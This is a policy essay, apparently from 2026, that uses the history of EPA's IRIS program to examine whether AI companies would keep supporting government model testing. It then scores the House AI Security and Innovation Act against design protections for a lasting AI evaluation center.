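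The evidence on state law is mixed, however. OpenAI has supported safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs endorsed four more California bills and said the company had changed its mind about some of them because of recent jumps in AI capabilities. A company that only wanted to escape state rules would be unlikely to support these measures. But OpenAI still hopes Congress will turn the state laws into a single national system, so its endorsements don't rule out a wish to escape state rules.

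The tests themselves may also help AI companies, which can fix flaws they learn about early. IRIS never gave chemical makers anything as valuable. OpenAI points out that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match, and OpenAI has made the same argument against leaving the testing to the states.

Government testing can also give AI companies credibility. Lehane writes that a technical lead will matter little if people do not trust AI enough to adopt it, and a government test offers reassurance that a company can't provide alone. Testing could increase sales, too. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation, which would favor companies that have been through one. Khan adds that testing could act as a tollbooth for startups, depending on which models it covers and who pays.

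OpenAI may also believe what it says about the dangers. It could have both motives, and its June proposal doesn't help show which is real, because a test that cannot stop a release burdens the company little in either case. OpenAI also doesn't speak for the whole industry. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described it in September as the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

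### Would the support survive a blocked release?

Companies paid little attention to IRIS while it was a reference database for EPA staff, and attacked it once its toxicity values cost them money. By analogy, AI companies will support government testing until a result keeps a valuable model off the market.

The evidence so far is mildly against this prediction. After the government delayed GPT-5.6, OpenAI asked for more regulation. In September, Lehane called for national safety requirements and shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop. Days later, OpenAI backed parts of a bill called the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside audits. Anthropic has gone further and proposed a power to block releases.

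But none of this has burdened the companies much yet. The GPT-5.6 delay lasted weeks and ended in clearance. An audit requirement does not necessarily let the auditor stop a launch, and Anthropic's proposal will place no burden on the company unless Congress adopts it. The accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29 is even weaker evidence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary.

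A proper test of the prediction would need a finding that delayed an important model for months while a competitor's stayed on sale. The prediction would be supported if the company then withheld its next model, lobbied to cut the testers' budget or powers, or pushed for a friendlier evaluator, especially if companies whose models had passed kept supporting the tests. It would count against the prediction if the company kept sharing its models and still supported the testers' funding and their power to block models. A complaint about one result would be weak evidence either way.

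Chemical regulation also suggests a third outcome. Companies want EPA's office for new chemicals to be well staffed because they need its approval, but they have also pressed it for favorable answers. If AI companies needed a test result before a launch, they might likewise defend the center's budget while fighting over its conclusions. This seems more likely than a campaign to close the center, because IRIS could only cost companies money, while a required test would also give them permission to sell. The center's budget would look healthy, and the damage would show up in its findings or in complaints from its staff.

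## Design choices for a lasting AI evaluation institute

Congress has not yet written the US center into law, so it can still add protections that IRIS never had. A bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 leaves out most of those protections, and it has a good chance of resembling whatever eventually passes.

### What the House bill contains

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would order the commerce secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days. The center, under its fourth name since 2023, would stay inside NIST, though the secretary could study whether to make it a separate agency of the Commerce Department.

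The director would have to test the most capable AI systems from the United States and from "foreign adversaries", a legal category that includes China and Russia. The center would also look for security flaws, compare American and foreign capabilities, set up a process for voluntary testing agreements with companies, and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. It would have no power to regulate. The secretary would report to two congressional committees every year on the center's budget, goals, staffing gaps and view of foreign competition. The director would have to publish the standards but could choose whether to publish test results.

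The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The amount is twice the center's 2026 limit but less than the $28.0 million the president requested for 2027. The center's legal basis would expire five years after enactment, which would be partway through fiscal 2032 if Congress passed the bill this winter.

The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. The wording is careless because the cap of 15 applies to everyone hired "under this subsection", which also contains the secretary's general power to hire staff. The sponsors probably meant to limit only the experts, but an unfriendly secretary could apply the cap to the center's whole staff.

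Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, Roll Call reported. He offered another to remove the cap on experts but withdrew both, saying the right numbers would be clearer when the bill was ready for a full House vote. Babin said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed, but that he didn't want the issue to endanger the bill.

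The House Science Committee then approved the bill 29 to 0, after adopting a substitute text with what it called conforming and technical changes, so the terms above should still hold. The committee also added work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on AI that does AI research by itself.

### Where the bill stands

The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the committee's June 25 vote as the last action. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. In February 2026, four senators introduced a similar bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). MeriTalk notes that a Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, so bipartisan support in committee has not been enough to produce a law before.

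Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also included the center in a much broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the center would certify private auditors, who would check the largest developers and send their reports to the center. Companies that broke the rules could be fined $1 million per violation, and some in the industry objected to the audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

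In July the two lawmakers introduced one part of that draft as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's rules on audits, risk assessments and incident reports. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a supporter of the draft, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI models.

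The annual defense bill is another possible route. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which the House bill would amend, passed as part of a defense bill. By mid-October the full House had passed a defense bill for fiscal 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. LawAI mentions provisions in the drafts on autonomous weapons and on how the military buys AI. It is unclear whether the final version will include the center.

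The table compares the House bill with eight protections suggested by the history of the chemical programs or by the particular weaknesses of AI testing.

| Design choice | House bill | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate for a product | Partly meets | Orders tests but sets no number or date |
| Publication by a set date | Misses | Leaves publication to the director |
| Agency comments on a clock and on the record | Partly meets | Requires consultation without a veto, but sets no deadline |
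| Testing apart from release decisions but tied to them | Partly meets | Gives the director a seat in White House discussions, but nobody has to respond to findings |
| Secure access to models | Misses | Relies on voluntary agreements with no minimum terms |
| More than one source of money | Misses | Provides only for appropriations, with no minimum |
| Protection for the director | Misses | Sets no term and no limit on dismissal |
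| Results held by partners abroad | Partly meets | Allows sharing but doesn't require it |

Even a law this limited would help, because no official could abolish the center with a memo, the way EPA's deputy administrator ended IRIS's central role. The unanimous vote may also have depended on leaving out the harder questions.

### A mandate for a product

If a law creates an office but doesn't require it to produce anything, the office's supporters have little to enforce. At NIOSH, a court enforced a specific duty to screen coal miners. Congress could give the center an equally specific duty, such as reporting each year on the four most capable new American models.

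The House bill sets deadlines only for administrative work, such as the annual report to Congress and a definition of "covered frontier systems", which is due within 180 days. So a director who tested only one American model and one Chinese model a year could probably claim to have obeyed the law.

Managers work toward whatever the law counts, so under a quota the center might run four quick tests instead of two good ones, or neglect a dangerous model that ranked fifth. Enforcement of the duty would also be uneven. A company that needed a test result before a launch would have a strong reason to sue over a late one, but a member of the public would struggle to show a court any personal harm from a missing report. Regular GAO audits would partly make up for this.

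The best objection to a detailed law is that it would freeze the methods. A 2023 law requiring tests of chatbot answers could have missed the agents that now break into computer networks. The House bill handles this well by letting the director update the definition of covered systems. But Khan, writing about OpenAI's similar proposal, warns that a body that revises its own standards is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it", here the companies. For binding requirements, she recommends the normal rulemaking safeguards, including public comment and a stated reason for each change. Congress could therefore set the product and its due date in law and leave the methods to guidelines that the center revises in public, much as the Red Book recommended for chemicals.

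The bill's five-year expiry also prevents a permanent freeze. But it means opponents would only have to block a renewal in 2031, which is easier than repealing a law.

### Publication by a set date

EPA could withhold the completed PFNA assessment because no law set a deadline for publishing it. The American center's public reports stopped in June 2026 for the same basic reason. A deadline is even more useful for AI because findings go out of date quickly.

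A workable rule might require the center to publish a summary within 30 days of a test, giving the model's name, the kinds of tests, the main results and the remaining uncertainty. Officials could remove details that would help someone misuse the model, but they would have to explain why in writing and renew the exception every 90 days. Congress's intelligence committees would receive the full report. For companies' own safety reports, Khan similarly suggests having an official settle disputes over redactions and keeping a confidential full copy so that someone can check what is missing.

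The strongest objection is that even a summary can reveal something dangerous. If the center reported that a popular model's safeguards against biological misuse had failed, people would know which model to attack. The center could first give the developer a short period to fix the problem, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. But there may be no fix, and officials would then have a good reason to use the exception. Some companies might also stop sharing models if they knew the center would publish bad results.

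The House bill, by contrast, would require the center to get a company's consent before publishing information the company gave it, and would exempt that information from public records requests. The bill doesn't specify whether this covers the center's own results from testing a model the company supplied. A cautious government lawyer would probably assume it does, which would give companies a veto over most reports on unreleased models.

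### Comments on a clock and on the record

Interagency review did the most damage to EPA's IRIS program when the White House could hold a draft indefinitely and keep its reasons secret. AI testers have more to gain from other agencies' comments than EPA did, but much less time to wait for them.

Suppose the center finishes testing a model on launch day, and the company replaces the model 300 days later. The next table shows how much of the model's life remains when the report comes out. The last column repeats the calculation for a model that lasts 77 days, roughly the time between the clearance of GPT-5.6 and the launch of the first GPT-6 models.

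| Length of review | Life left, 300-day model | Life left, 77-day model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 95% | 82% |
| 45 days, EPA's limit for each review after 2009 | 85% | 42% |
| 180 days | 40% | None |
| 225 days, the average first White House review before 2008 | 25% | None |

A six-month review therefore takes up 60 percent of the longer-lived model's life, compared with 2.5 percent for a toxicity value that regulators use for 20 years.

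Updates make the problem worse. If the developer changes the 300-day model every 90 days, a report held in review for six months describes a version two updates old. Reviewers could reasonably ask for a new test, but if that took 30 days and went through another six-month review, the results would also be out of date before they appeared. The center might never publish anything about a current version. If review were limited to 45 days, testing and review would take 75 days, so a report on each version could come out before the next version did. The naphthalene assessment at IRIS got stuck in the same kind of cycle, but over years.

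The example overstates the loss somewhat. The developer can learn of a flaw privately and fix it during the review, so the delay mostly hurts customers, researchers and other governments. Many people also keep using old models, and nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded.

Two weeks would be a sensible limit for routine comments. The center would publish them with its answers, put any classified ones in the version for Congress, and treat silence as consent. With so little time, a busy intelligence agency might miss a real danger. The more serious objection is that agencies could go around the process, as the Pentagon and others did over trichloroethylene, since a legal deadline would not prevent private phone calls.

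The House bill requires the director to consult the White House science office, the intelligence agencies and the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments. The bill doesn't let them block a report, but it sets no time limit on the consultation. The public would see none of it, because the secretary would describe it only in the annual report to the two committees.

### Testing apart from release decisions

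Whoever decides whether to release a model has to weigh its benefits, the company's losses and foreign competition. A tester who also made that decision would be under pressure to adjust the test results to fit it. But separating the two roles completely is also risky. IRIS lost some of its support inside EPA after the program offices stopped drafting assessments.

Officials who use the center's results could help choose which dangers it tests for, but the center would reach its own conclusions. If it reported a serious danger, a named official, such as the national cyber director, would have to reply in writing within, say, ten days and explain what the government would do. Requiring a written reply is more important for AI than for chemicals because officials can delay a model, as they did with GPT-5.6, without having to explain themselves in a published rule.

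The Red Book raises the best objection to separate assessors, which is that they tend to follow their own interests and deliver late. AI testing also has a shortage of qualified people, and splitting them between two offices could leave both too weak. Decision-makers could rely on the center's staff for technical advice, which would take few extra resources, but they would have to sign the decision themselves.

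The House bill gets part of this right by giving the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. But it would also bar federal and state government bodies from using information from a company to regulate that company's related activities. This clause would keep many of the center's findings from having the influence that IRIS values had. The bill would also make maintaining American leadership in AI part of the center's job, which creates the same conflict of aims as the president's budget request.

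The broader draft would move the center closer to regulation by having it certify auditors and receive incident reports. These duties would make the center more useful to the government but would give companies more reason to fight over who runs it.

### Secure access to models

EPA's IRIS program offers little guidance on how an AI evaluation institute could get safety data from companies, because IRIS staff relied on published studies. EPA's pesticide office is a better model, since a company cannot sell a pesticide if it refuses to give the office its safety studies.

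Congress could impose a similar duty on AI developers, as the EU has done in part. It could also make access a condition of federal contracts, which wouldn't require general power over the industry. This approach would fail if a company didn't want the contract or lost it in a dispute with the government, as Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon suggests could happen. The weakest useful option is a voluntary agreement with fixed terms, such as a three-year duration and 90 days' notice to leave. The notice period would prevent a company from suddenly withdrawing a model because it expected a bad result.

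Any of these would require the government to protect some of the world's most valuable trade secrets, and a theft could do more harm than many of the tests would prevent. Opponents can also argue that compulsion would make the tests worse, because a company acting under orders might supply the model but give little help with testing it. Khan points out that testers need advanced methods and the developers' own talent as well as access, and that the government currently has none of these.

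This is a good reason to keep cooperation as the normal arrangement, but a weak reason to have no alternative if cooperation fails. Under the House bill, the director would create a process for voluntary agreements, but the bill sets no minimum length, notice period or testing time for them.

### More than one source of money

Congress refused to cut IRIS in 2018 and 2019, which kept its scientists employed, so a center that depends on appropriations can survive attempts to cut it. The center would be safer with its own line in the spending law and a minimum amount than with the current "up to" $10 million. Other agencies could pay for tests they request, which would give the center some income if one committee turned against it, but those agencies would also expect a say in its priorities.

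Whether to charge companies fees is a harder choice. At EPA, fees coincided with staff shortages and complaints of pressure for favorable answers, and the pressure could be worse in AI because so few companies would pay. Khan counts roughly five leading developers. If they split half of a $40 million budget equally, each would pay $4 million, and losing one would cut the center's income by a tenth. A company could put pressure on the center by threatening to stop paying, without mentioning a particular test.

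Congress could reduce the risk of capture by setting the fee in law, collecting it from every large developer whether or not the center tests its models, and paying it into a common fund. Companies would still lobby over the size of the fee when it came up for renewal. Fees are probably worth having only as a supplement, and the center could do without them if Congress gave it a reliable minimum budget. The House bill includes neither a fee nor a minimum budget.

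### Protection for the director

The evidence for protecting the director comes more from AI than from chemical risk assessment, since the center lost two directors in 2026. By law, the director of NIOSH has a six-year term, but the health secretary can end it early, and the term didn't prevent the layoffs of 2025.

A fixed term of four or five years would at least make a dismissal look unusual. Congress could also require written reasons 30 days in advance and have a career deputy take over temporarily. It already requires such notice for inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving that notice, and a judge later found this unlawful but didn't reinstate them. So a notice rule may discourage or expose a dismissal, but Congress can't rely on it to prevent one.

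Protecting the director from dismissal also weakens democratic control. An elected government should be able to act if a director is incompetent, too close to the companies or too quick to see danger. Allowing dismissal for stated performance reasons would meet most of this objection, though a determined commerce secretary could always find such reasons. The House bill requires only that the director be qualified and doesn't address dismissal. Since it also lets the director decide what to publish, the secretary could control publication by choosing the director.

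### Results held by partners abroad

California could draft its own value for ethylene oxide because the studies were public and the state had toxicologists. Few American states could make their own assessment of an unreleased AI model, but the UK institute could if it had the American center's tests and results.

The two governments could agree in advance to keep copies of each other's test materials and findings, and let each institute publish conclusions from tests it ran itself. Since they have already tested models together, the extra cost would be small compared with that of building a second institute.

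Sharing dangerous tests makes leaks more likely, since thieves can target every copy. Companies may also worry that a foreign government will use their secrets to help its own industry. The partners could limit the most sensitive biological and cyber material to a few cleared people and share the rest more widely.

The House bill would let the director share information and exchange staff with similar institutes, except those in adversary countries. A partner that already held the American center's results could publish them even after an administration had stopped the center from doing so. But an administration that wanted to suppress results would be reluctant to share them for that reason, and a future director could decide to share nothing. American officials could also still press companies to keep models from the British, as they did in September 2026.
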